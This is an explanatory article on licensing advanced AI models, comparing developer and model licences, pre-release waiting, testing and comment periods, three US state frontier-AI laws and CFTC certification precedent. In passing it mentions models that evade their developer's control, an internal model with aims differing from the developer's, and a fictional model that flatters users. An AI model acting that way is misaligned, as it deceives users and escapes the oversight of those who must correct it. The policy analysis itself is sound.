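# Public comment and pre-release testing periods under licensing of advanced AI models

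## Licences for developers, licences for models, and the wait before release

Licensing of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) requires a company to get a government's permission before it builds or releases the most capable models. These are often called frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, though each law or bill defines them differently. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it, either to selected partners or to everyone.

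Proposals differ over what a licence covers. A developer licence permits a company to build or release advanced models, subject to conditions that apply for as long as the company holds it. A model licence covers only one model, so the company needs another for the next. A possible compromise is a developer licence with a waiting period, a set time that must pass between notifying the regulator of a new model and releasing it. Outsiders can use this time to test the model or comment on it.

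### What a licence is

A licence allows its holder to do something that is forbidden to everyone else. *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), an essay by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), traces licensing to a 1217 revision of Magna Carta and to an English statute of 1552 that required licences for ale-houses. In return for the licence, the publican answered for the "abuses and disorders" of the house.

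A licence protects its holder from competitors and imposes duties in return. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had both in mind when he asked Congress for an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale and could take the licence away. A former chairman of the FCC, which oversees more than three million spectrum licences, thinks this would be a mistake. In his experience, broadcasters gradually wore down the public-interest conditions on their licences but kept the protection from competitors. He adds that anyone can download and modify a smaller open model, much as anyone can set up a pirate radio station. A waiting period before release is a duty like the broadcasters' public-interest conditions, and AI companies could press to shorten it.

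A developer licence resembles a driver's licence. A driver who passes the test may drive any ordinary car, including cars designed after the test, and the state can withdraw the licence for bad driving. A model licence resembles the approval that many countries require for each type of car before the manufacturer may sell it. Each approval covers only one type.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a model licence in detail, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A company that planned to train a model with more than some large amount of computing power would first need authorisation. During training, the regulator would list requirements for that model, and the company would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the company would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and issue a document setting the terms of lawful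 deployment. This scheme needs no separate waiting period, because the company must wait for the regulator's approval, however long that takes. Under a developer licence with a waiting period, by contrast, the company may release the model when the period ends, unless someone has the power to stop it.

### The stages at which a government could require permission

Release is the last of several points at which a government could step in. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024), written while licensing was under consideration in the United States Senate, divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: assembling a large cluster of specialised chips, training the model on it, and deploying the result. In its example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would obtain a second licence to train a model in them and, after training, apply for a third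 to offer the model to customers.

Smith was open to a single licence instead of three. A government could grant it before development begins, with conditions that run through training and deployment, or require it only for deployment and then review how safely the company had trained the model. Whatever the structure, he wanted licences to depend on verified evaluations at regular intervals during training, before deployment and afterwards. A company's licence can therefore require testing without separate approval of each model.

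His reason for starting early was that a foreign state could steal the model from an insecure computing cluster before the developer applies to release it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had made the same point in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), and added that companies use models internally and try them on small groups well before a wide release, which blurs the line between development and deployment. They compared a development licence to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need for test flights, and to the registration that American law requires of people who handle certain dangerous pathogens. They noted in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity at each stage. Nuclear power offers a precedent for permission at two stages, since a reactor needs both a construction permit and an operating licence, as *Constitutional Law and AI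 Governance* (2025) points out.

A waiting period before release applies only to the third stage. It does not address a model that a spy copies during training, or one that the company uses internally and never sells. The law can cover those cases only through the conditions of the developer licence.

### Waiting, testing and commenting

A pre-release period can take more than one form. The simplest is a waiting period, which begins when the company files a release notice stating that it intends to release a model. During the wait, officials read the filing and decide whether they have grounds to object.

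American drug law once worked much like this. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped a liquid medicine that it had checked for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe and giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse it. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the time to 180 days and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness, as *Certified Safe* recounts. The trials gave officials new evidence to review, which a longer wait alone would not have done.

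A testing period is a waiting period in which government or independent evaluators test the model. It should produce evidence, independent of the developer's claims, about matters such as whether the model can help a non-expert design a biological weapon or how easily a user can get round its safeguards. The quality of that evidence depends on much more than the length of the period. Anderljung and colleagues want outside testers to have expertise, money, sufficient time and access under conditions close to real use, and they warn that shallow testing can give false assurance.

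A comment period is a fixed time in which anyone may submit written views to a public authority before it decides. It produces objections, facts that officials did not have, and a record of what each commenter wanted. It will not produce many measurements of an unreleased model, because most commenters cannot use the model.

All of this can happen in the same 30 days. But a statute that specifies only a 30-day wait doesn't require any of it, and the delay costs the company money whether or not anyone uses the time.

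### Why American law treats rules and licences differently

In the United States, the public's right to comment depends on whether an agency is making a rule or adjudicating, a distinction drawn in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. Harrington and Sheffner (2021) explain in *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, an overview for Congress, that rulemaking generally concerns the future and affects broad classes of unnamed people, while adjudication settles a particular case between particular parties.

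Two Supreme Court cases about taxes in Denver show why the difference matters. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged a tax to the residents of one district, and the Court held that they were entitled to an oral hearing. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), state boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city, and the Court held that nobody was entitled to a hearing. A small group whose members are each affected on individual grounds has a constitutional claim to be heard that the general public lacks. Congress later gave the wider public the chance to comment on proposed rules.

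The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* classes licensing as adjudication. It defines adjudication as the process of making an order, and an "order" as an agency's final disposition of a matter "other than rule making but including licensing". A "license" includes permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and other forms of permission, and "licensing" includes granting, renewing, suspending or amending a licence and attaching conditions to it. These definitions plainly cover developer licences and model licences, and very probably also cover a regulator's clearance of one release under a developer licence.

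In the National Archives text, the duty to publish a proposal and invite written views appears in a separate section that covers only rule making. For adjudication without a formal hearing, the Act prescribes "virtually no procedures", according to *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that studies agency procedure. Agencies also make important decisions this way. In *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication*, Asimow (2023) counts new drug approvals and bank charters among the decisions that agencies make without any legal duty to hold an evidentiary hearing, and he finds that procedures vary between programmes.

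The distinction between general rules and specific decisions is not always clear. The statutory definition of a rule includes statements of "particular applicability", apparently so that agencies could set rates or approve corporate reorganisations under the more flexible rulemaking procedure, according to ACUS. Harrington and Sheffner describe *Anaconda Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, in which an environmental regulation applied to a single company, but the court declined to require a trial-type hearing because many other people had an interest in the outcome. Someone might similarly argue that the release of a powerful model concerns everybody and so calls for public comment. The statute's words "including licensing" count against that argument, and courts often keep to the distinction between the general and the specific.

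None of this forbids public comment on a licence. Congress could require it by statute, and an agency could provide for it in its own regulations, but courts may not add procedures that neither the Constitution nor a statute requires. Congress would need to word such a statute carefully, because requiring a hearing "on the record" would bring in trial-type proceedings, with witnesses and cross-examination, which would suit few product launches. The general standards that every licensed developer must meet would ordinarily be rules, so the public could comment on them by default through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule.

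### The argument for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should target large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They propose a test for which firms to regulate, but not a licence, and they leave open whether the duties should be light disclosure or something like the supervision of nuclear plants.

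They argue partly that legal definitions of a dangerous model become outdated. California's Senate Bill 1047, which failed in 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a later version added a minimum training cost of $100 million. OpenAI then released o1, which gained much of its ability from computation done while answering questions, and the smaller o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding although it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Counting the operations is also difficult, because it is unclear whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data.

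They also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A company may guard an important algorithm badly, or fail to vet an employee who turns out to be a saboteur. It may also have one model that can act capably on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. The risk may come from running the two together.

Their comparison with other industries bears most directly on waiting periods. American law regulates banks and insurers largely as firms, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates drugs product by product, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI is more like banking, because attackers find new ways around a model's safeguards and the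 company keeps changing the systems around the model. If they are right, a test before release shows only what the product was like when it was tested, and the regulator needs continuing authority over the company however well the test goes.

They consider two objections. The first is that a developer might split itself into several companies, each below the spending threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer to this.

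Developer licences also give the regulator no occasion to examine each new model, as an application for a model licence would, and this leads people to propose a waiting period before release. The regulator reviews the company's security, staff and procedures when it grants the licence, but two years later the company may be ready to release a model that nobody had in mind then. The earlier review cannot provide assurance about that model because, as Anderljung and colleagues stress, dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly.

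Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered developers report at regular intervals on new capabilities and on the tests they have run. Between reports, a developer might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whether it calls the step a new model, a change to an old one or a new form of training. They favour this partly because the law would not have to define a "new model". That seems workable for disclosure, since a company in doubt can file a report and carry on. Under a waiting period, however, the company has to know whether it may lawfully release on a given day, so the law must define the event that starts the period. This brings back much of the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid.

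Whether a waiting period can work under a developer licence depends on the regulator's ability to specify what starts it, use the time well and act on what it learns. Current bills differ on who should be able to stop a release. The delay a waiting period adds is the number of days by which a release comes later than it otherwise would have. That may be far fewer than the days in the statute if the company would have spent them on its own tests. Precedents include agencies that take comments on rules, regulators that license a firm and still look at its products, and the voluntary federal review of new models that began in the United States in June 2026.

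## How a waiting period attaches to a developer's licence

A legislature can attach a waiting period to a developer licence in at least four ways. It can make advance notice of each release a condition of the licence. It can let the developer certify that a new model meets the rules, and give the regulator the power to suspend the release. It can have the regulator approve a plan of future changes, so that later versions within the plan need no new waiting period. Or it can keep the developer licence for ordinary models and add a model licence for the most dangerous ones.

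As a rule of thumb, a scheme is still developer licensing if the company may release a model under its own licence when the regulator does nothing. If the company must hold the model back until the regulator acts, the model needs separate permission, whatever the statute calls it.

### Advance notice

Under this design, a licensed developer files a release notice at least a fixed number of days, say 30, before it releases a new model. The notice identifies the version, describes its tests and safeguards, and explains how the company will offer it. The waiting period begins when the company files the notice. Officials read the notice, question the company and may test the model. If they take no action before the period ends, the company may release the model.

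Adding a waiting period to a developer's licence doesn't turn it into a licence for the model, because the regulator makes no decision about the model. If officials find a serious problem, they can only use their powers over the company, such as suspending its licence, unless the statute also lets them stop the release. Suspension could halt the company's other work too, so a regulator may well hesitate to use it over one worrying test result.

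Careless drafting could turn the notice into an application for approval. If the waiting period starts only when the regulator accepts the notice as complete, officials can delay a release for as long as they keep asking for documents, and the developer can no longer treat their silence as consent. A rule that lists what a notice must contain, and gives officials a few days to reject an incomplete one, would prevent most of this. Developers also often adjust a model until its launch, so the law must either freeze the model on the day of filing or specify how much it may change before the waiting period restarts.

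*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar scheme that expressly excludes licensing and mandatory standards. Developers would have to enter each qualifying model in a national register before deployment, with details such as its size, training data, computing power and test results. The scheme would group models into families, require full entries only for the most capable ones, and have developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. To enforce registration, the paper proposes fining companies a percentage of annual turnover and requiring businesses that use frontier models to check that those models are registered. Adding a minimum number of days between entry and deployment would be enough to turn such a register into a notice system.

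### Certification by the developer

Under self-certification, the developer files a declaration that the model meets published standards, together with the evidence. The waiting period starts when the regulator receives the filing. If the regulator has doubts, it can issue a stay, which extends the period while it examines the filing. If it doesn't respond before the period ends, the developer may release the model. American derivatives exchanges already launch many new contracts under a similar procedure.

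A certification commits the company to more than a notice does, because the company vouches for a conclusion and a false declaration can be an offence in itself. The regulator can also respond in proportion to the problem, by holding back one model and leaving the rest of the company's business alone.

A developer needs a definite standard to certify against. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's failed SB 1047 would have required developers to assess risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audit, and would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The word "unreasonable" is so broad that a company could certify almost any model and a regulator could still stay its release. Certification would work better against narrower rules, such as a requirement that an independent team has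 tried to bypass the safeguards and that the company has fixed the problems the team found.

The scheme remains developer licensing as long as stays are rare and short. If a stay lasts until the regulator is satisfied, it becomes model licensing, because the company cannot release the model without an official's consent. This could also happen informally if companies that fear a public stay show each model to officials first and file only after getting private approval. The statutory waiting period would then cover little of the actual review.

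### A change plan approved in advance

When a manufacturer applies to the FDA to market a medical device with AI software, it can include a "predetermined change control plan" describing the changes it plans to make to the software. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the FDA authorises these changes as part of the application, so the manufacturer can make them later without applying again. The law firm expects the plans to be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

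The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), sets out what a plan must include, how the FDA will review it, what labelling and quality-control duties apply, and when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). It includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers decide when to make a new submission. Manufacturers can use a plan however strict the first review is, because plans are available on each of three routes to market, including full pre-market approval and the lighter clearance known as 510(k).

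For a frontier model, the developer would file the plan with the first release notice for a family of models. The plan would list the kinds of change the developer expects to make, the tests it will run after each one, and the results at which it must stop and file again. The regulator would have to approve the plan expressly; silence would not count as approval. Once the plan is in force, the developer can release later versions within its limits without filing or waiting, as long as it runs the agreed tests and keeps the records.

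The plan makes the FDA's system less strict, but it is still product licensing because the manufacturer needs permission for the device itself. If the plan were attached to a developer licence, it would make a system of notices less strict in the same way. The scheme would count as developer licensing if the first model needed only a notice, and as model licensing with fewer renewals if the first model needed approval.

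The analogy is weaker on predictability. A company that makes software for reading scans has a fairly good idea of what next year's version will do, but further training can give a general-purpose model abilities that its developer did not plan. A list of permitted training methods would therefore offer little protection. The limits would have to be based on test results, so they would be only as good as the tests, and the regulator would need to reopen old plans as tests become outdated.

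### A second licence for the riskiest models

In the last design, the developer licence covers most releases, perhaps with a notice period, but models above some danger threshold also need a model licence. For these models, the developer submits an application with evidence. A statute may give the regulator a deadline, but the developer may not release the model until the regulator approves it.

This design lets officials spend their time on the few models that might do great harm, but it is difficult to decide which models those are before anyone has examined them. A company would gain much more by staying under the threshold than by avoiding a 30-day notice, so disputes about where a model falls would be sharper than under the other designs.

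### What three states already require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that impose duties on developers each time they release a frontier model. The laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" with extra duties. New York originally defined large developers by computing power but later amended its law to use California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

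California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, came first. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. Catastrophic risk here means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. A developer that already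 publishes this information in a longer technical document has met the requirement.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same duty in nearly the same words and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also comes closer to a licence, because no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or the information in the statement changes. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act sets no test of competence or safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the minimum revenue that brings a company under the rule. If a company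 fails to publish a required report or breaks its own framework, the state can seek larger penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois House passed Senate Bill 315 by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count it as the third state law of its kind. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the transparency report requirement, with the summaries in machine-readable form, and from January 2027 requires a disclosure statement like New York's. It is the only one of the three laws to require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor examines whether the company has followed the act's rules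 on frameworks and reports, but does so after the releases in question, sometimes many months after.

None of the three laws requires a company to wait between posting the report and opening the model to customers, or makes the release depend on an official's view of the report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes this approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while public bodies check the claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but a weaker one against a notice period, which doesn't prescribe how to make or test a model.

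A legislature could turn these laws into a notice system with a short amendment that changes "before, or concurrently with" to "at least 30 days before" and requires the company to send the report to an agency. New York's regulator can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, but it probably could not impose a waiting period on its own, since that would contradict the legislature's permission to publish at the moment of release.

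### What starts the clock

All four designs need a trigger, an event that obliges the company to file. A trigger can be based on the computing power used in training, measured capability, or a judgement that the company has substantially modified a model. The table shows how each type of trigger would apply to common kinds of release.

| Release | Computing power | Measured capability | Substantial modification |
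|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Wait if training passed the threshold | Wait if test results cross the line | Wait, because the model is new |
| Fine-tuned version (an existing model with some further training) | Wait every time, if the count includes the original training | Wait if the new results cross the line | Depends on the definition |
| Weekly update | Same as a fine-tuned version, if the update involves training | Company must retest every week to find out | Usually no wait, though small changes add up |
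| New tool, such as a web browser the model can operate | No wait, because nobody trained anything | Wait if the tests cover model and tool together and the results cross the line | Probably no wait, because the model is the same |
| New price tier | No wait | Wait only if the tier allows more computing per answer and the tests cover that setting | No wait |

One advantage of a threshold based on computing power is that a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Such a threshold is harder to apply to later versions, because the three state laws count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change. Every descendant of a model above 10^26 operations is therefore above it too, and a waiting period triggered by this number alone would restart with each weekly update. A legislature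 could count only the computing added since the last version that went through a wait, but important gains can come from little added computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that training after the main run once took about one per cent of the total computing, and that observers in 2025 put it at 10 to 20 per cent, with much of the improvement in ability coming from that part. They also ask how the count should work if models one day learn continuously while customers use them, since all the computing spent on running the model might then count as training.

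A computing threshold also does not cover the new tool or the new price tier. This is sensible for most price tiers. But Ball and Ramakrishnan note that models such as o1 do better on many tasks when they have more time to work on an answer. An expensive tier that offers ten times as much thinking can therefore give users abilities that nobody measured at the standard setting.

Measured capability is closer than training cost to what the public cares about. A rule based on capability might require a wait for any system that gives a non-expert substantial help with a biological weapon, whatever it cost to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They also warn that a law which applies only to companies whose models show dangerous properties would reward companies for not looking for those properties.

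The second objection is weaker under a developer licence than in its original setting, which was the question of which companies a statute should cover at all. A licensed company is already covered, and its licence can oblige it to run the tests, so it cannot escape the rules by staying ignorant of what its models can do. It can still test half-heartedly, however. The score on a dangerous-capability test depends partly on how hard the testers try to draw the ability out, and a company that faces a wait above a certain score has no reason to try very hard. The regulator would need outside testers to repeat some of the measurements. This is circular, because the waiting period was supposed to provide the time for outside testing.

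The state laws use the phrase "substantial modification" without defining it. Each law requires a large developer to explain, in its published framework, how it determines when it has modified a model enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they are not required to have a framework, so they have no written test. A large developer that changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

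Letting a company define which updates are minor is reasonable under a disclosure law, where too broad a definition means the public misses a document. Under a waiting period, the company would be deciding how often it has to wait, and it would have a strong reason to call its updates minor. The regulator would therefore have to approve the definition, most naturally when it grants the licence or receives the first notice for a family of models. Once approved, the definition would serve as a change plan. Each new version should also be compared with the last version that went through a wait, not the one just before it, or a company could make a large change through a series of small updates without waiting.

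Any of these triggers will become outdated. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that California's Department of Technology must consider every year whether the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer need updating. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature. A licensing agency with the power to adjust the trigger by rule could update it faster.

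A workable system would use company size to decide who needs a licence, require a waiting period for every new base model, and use agreed test results to decide which later versions also need one. Computing power would then serve mainly as advance warning of a large new model.

### Models that stay inside the company

The state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. Without this exception, a company would have to report a model's release before giving it to outside testers. But whether the exception covers early customers who receive a model "for evaluation" and use it in their ordinary work could be disputed.

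Use by the company's own staff falls outside the definition, so a waiting period triggered by release never starts. The company might use a model for a year to write its software or run its experiments before any customer sees it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. They also imagine a developer that builds new models or monitors its computer security with a model whose aims differ from the developer's. The harm could then spread through everything else the company makes, and a wait before public release would come too late.

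California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The company can choose that schedule itself in California but needs the regulator's agreement in New York and Illinois. The summaries are confidential. Officials might not hear of a serious problem for almost three months unless it is a reportable incident, and some kinds of incident are reportable only after somebody has died or been injured.

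A licence could also require the company to give notice when it starts to rely on a new model internally. Putting a waiting period on internal use is harder, because the company has to run the model to test it and no clear line separates testing from use. The state laws refer in passing to using a model "extensively internally" but set no threshold for how much use that is. It would probably be more practical for the licence to require particular precautions from the day training ends, such as limits on what an untested model may access.

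### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its outputs. Some companies publish them so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Publishing weights falls under the statutory definition of deployment, which includes making a model available for copying and modification.

Publishing a model weakens every design that depends on correcting mistakes later. When a model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can add a safeguard overnight, and a regulator can order it to withdraw the model. After publication, a regulator can still suspend the company's licence, but the copies will keep working. Users, who are not bound by any change plan, can retrain the copies and remove their safeguards. McKernon and colleagues' rule that businesses may use only registered models would help a little, because a model that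 lost its registration would also lose its commercial customers, but the rule would not stop a criminal who had downloaded a copy.

Testers have to check much more during the wait before a model's weights are published than before an ordinary release. They would need to try retraining the model themselves, as future users will. There is also a good case for requiring the regulator's express approval to publish a frontier model's weights, even where other releases can go ahead if the regulator stays silent. This would burden researchers and small firms that rely on free models, and the rule could not be enforced against a foreign developer with no licence to lose. A milder version would let the developer offer the model on its own servers first and publish the weights some months later if no serious problem has appeared.

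The state laws require a report for a "new" frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. They arguably don't require one when a company that has sold access to a model for nine months publishes its weights unchanged. A statute with a waiting period should therefore name the publication of weights as a separate trigger.

### One company's year under each design

Tarnbrook is a fictional licensed developer. In March it releases a new model to customers through its own servers. In April it gives the model a little extra training to correct its tendency to flatter users. In July it releases a version with further training that is much better at programming. In September it adds a tool that lets the model operate a computer, but leaves the weights unchanged. In December it publishes the weights of the March model.

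This example assumes a waiting period of 30 days. Under advance notice and certification, a new or substantially modified model, or the publication of weights, triggers the period. The regulator agrees that the April correction is minor. Tarnbrook's change plan allows any change that keeps the whole system, including its tools, below agreed limits on tests of dangerous capability. The July version stays below them, but the September tool raises the score for computer attacks above the limit. Under the two-tier design, releases above the same limit need a model licence, and publishing weights always needs one. Releases below the limit need a notice if the model is new or substantially modified.

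| Release | Advance notice | Certification | Change plan | Two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: new model | 30 days | 30 days, possible stay | 30 days; regulator also decides on the plan | 30 days |
| April: small correction | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| July: better programmer | 30 days | 30 days, possible stay | No wait | 30 days |
| September: computer tool | No wait | No wait | 30 days | Wait for approval |
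| December: weights published | 30 days | 30 days, possible stay | 30 days | Wait for approval |

Advance notice, certification and the change plan each produce three waiting periods for Tarnbrook. The change plan saves no time over the year, but it moves one wait from the harmless July version to the September tool, which the tests had not found harmless. With two tiers, Tarnbrook has two notice periods and two applications, and it cannot know in advance how long the applications will take.

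Much of this depends on the wording of the trigger. If the legislature had copied California's phrase, Tarnbrook could probably have published its weights in December without notice, and the only irreversible kind of release would have been among the easiest to make. If its engineers had been using the July version since May to write code for next year's model, none of the four designs would have made them wait, and the regulator might first have learned of this use from a quarterly summary.

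## Regulators that license the firm and still check each product

American law already has schemes much like the ones Tarnbrook faced. A futures exchange certifies a new contract and can start trading it the next business day. A stock exchange proposes a change to its rules and waits, sometimes for months, while the public comments. A builder tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it will follow a permit written for all building sites, and starts digging two weeks later. The FDA spent five years trying to design a similar scheme for companies that make medical software before giving up.

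### Futures exchanges

A futures exchange offers standard contracts whose value depends on something such as the price of wheat or the rate of inflation. An exchange that serves the general public must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Like a developer licence, registration lets the exchange offer many kinds of contract and imposes continuing duties, such as monitoring trades and listing only contracts that traders can't easily manipulate.

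Until 2000 each contract also needed its own permission, and the exchange had to show that trading in it would not be contrary to the public interest. The CFTC took this to mean, among other things, that businesses could use the contract to discover prices or to protect themselves against price changes. The CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) lists some of the contracts that passed: mortgage rates in 1975, share indices in 1982, consumer prices in 1985 and Atlanta temperatures in 1999. The agency never refused a contract for lacking an economic purpose. Exchanges still complained about the process. A witness from the Minneapolis Grain Exchange told Congress in 1982 that it was "very costly and time consuming".

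Congress abolished the requirement in 2000 and let exchanges certify their own contracts. This is an unusually clear case of a legislature replacing product licences with a licence for the firm and a short notice for each product. The CFTC now says the old test was hard to apply and of little use in deciding what to prohibit, but it wrote this while arguing for a narrow reading of its present powers. The lack of refusals doesn't prove the test was useless either, because exchanges may have dropped their weakest ideas before filing.

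*Listing products for trading by certification*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), currently requires the exchange to file the contract's terms, the intended listing date, a certification that the product complies with the law, and an analysis explaining why, with supporting documents or citations. The exchange must post the submission on its website at the same time, but may black out confidential parts. The CFTC must receive the filing by the opening of business on the business day before listing. The Federal Register's *provisions common to registered entities* (2024) puts the opening at 8:15 a.m., so an exchange that files at 8 a.m. on Tuesday can start trading at 8:15 a.m. on Wednesday.

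Nobody at the CFTC has to approve the contract in that time. A certification is the exchange's own finding that it has complied, as the National Law Review's *Prediction Markets Overview* points out. CFTC staff can ask for more evidence, but the agency's general power to stay a listing applies only while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or considers a petition to change the contract's terms. The commissioners cannot delegate the decision to staff. They could hardly make it in one business day, so most real scrutiny has to come after trading begins.

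The rules allow an even lighter procedure for some swaps, a type of financial contract. An exchange can certify a class of swaps at once if every swap in it uses a pricing method already used in a certified or approved product. The CFTC can cancel the class certification and require separate filings. This resembles a change plan for an AI model, except that officials can check whether two pricing formulas are identical far more easily than whether two models are equally dangerous.

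An exchange that wants more certainty can voluntarily ask for approval. Media Derivatives asked in 2010 for approval of contracts on the opening-weekend revenue of the film *Takers*. Film studios objected, so CFTC staff examined whether the contracts could help anyone manage risk. The agency approved them in June, but a month later Congress banned futures on box-office receipts, and the contracts never traded.

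### The dispute over elections and sport

The same 2010 statute also lets the CFTC prohibit certain event contracts, which pay out according to whether something happens. To be prohibited, a contract must involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, and the agency must find it contrary to the public interest. The eCFR's *Review of event contracts based upon certain excluded commodities* gives the procedure that the CFTC adopted in 2011. The agency notifies the exchange, announces a 90-day review on its website and asks the exchange to suspend trading. It must issue an order by the end of the review unless the exchange requests or agrees to an extension.

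The rule does not require public comment, but the CFTC has sometimes invited it. In December 2020 the exchange ErisX certified contracts on American football games, meant mainly to let bookmakers hedge their risks. The CFTC opened a review eight days after receiving the filing and posted questions for the public, which drew 25 letters. ErisX withdrew the contracts one day before the deadline, so there was no formal decision that anyone could cite or appeal. A commissioner later said that staff had already drafted an order prohibiting the contracts.

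The CFTC prohibited a set of election contracts from the exchange Nadex in 2012, after a review of about three months. In June 2023 another exchange, Kalshi, certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC took public comments and prohibited the contracts in September, partly because it feared that traders might spread false information to influence elections. Kalshi sued. A year later a federal judge struck down the order, holding that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025. The CFTC had met its 90-day review deadline, but the ruling that it had exceeded its power came about fifteen months after Kalshi certified the contracts.

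Exchanges also listed sports contracts through certification, and these became the most visible part of the business. Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets, the exchanges that offer event contracts, exceeded $25 billion in 2025. Many states regard sports contracts as illegal gambling. The exchanges and the CFTC reply that federal law overrides state gambling law on registered exchanges.

The federal appeals courts were split two to one in November 2026, with three petitions pending at the Supreme Court, according to Vladeck in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. Tupikova (2026) reports in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* that Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia have asked the Court to take New Jersey's case. In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and the next day Utah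 prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies.

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a new rule for these reviews. Under the timetable in EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the agency must open a review within 10 days of listing and send its written concerns by day 15. The exchange may answer by day 30. A senior official may recommend action by day 60, the exchange may reply by day 70, and the commissioners may issue an order by day 90. If they issue none, the contract may stay on the market. The older rule required an order ("shall") but did not specify what would happen if the agency failed to issue one.

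The new rule also defines gaming as the game itself, not the bet on it, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The CFTC can therefore review a contract on a football match but not one on an election, though it had twice prohibited election contracts under the same statute. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* reports that a Democratic senator wants Congress to strike the rule down. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, had already accused the agency of misapplying the law to bind itself in red tape. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication.

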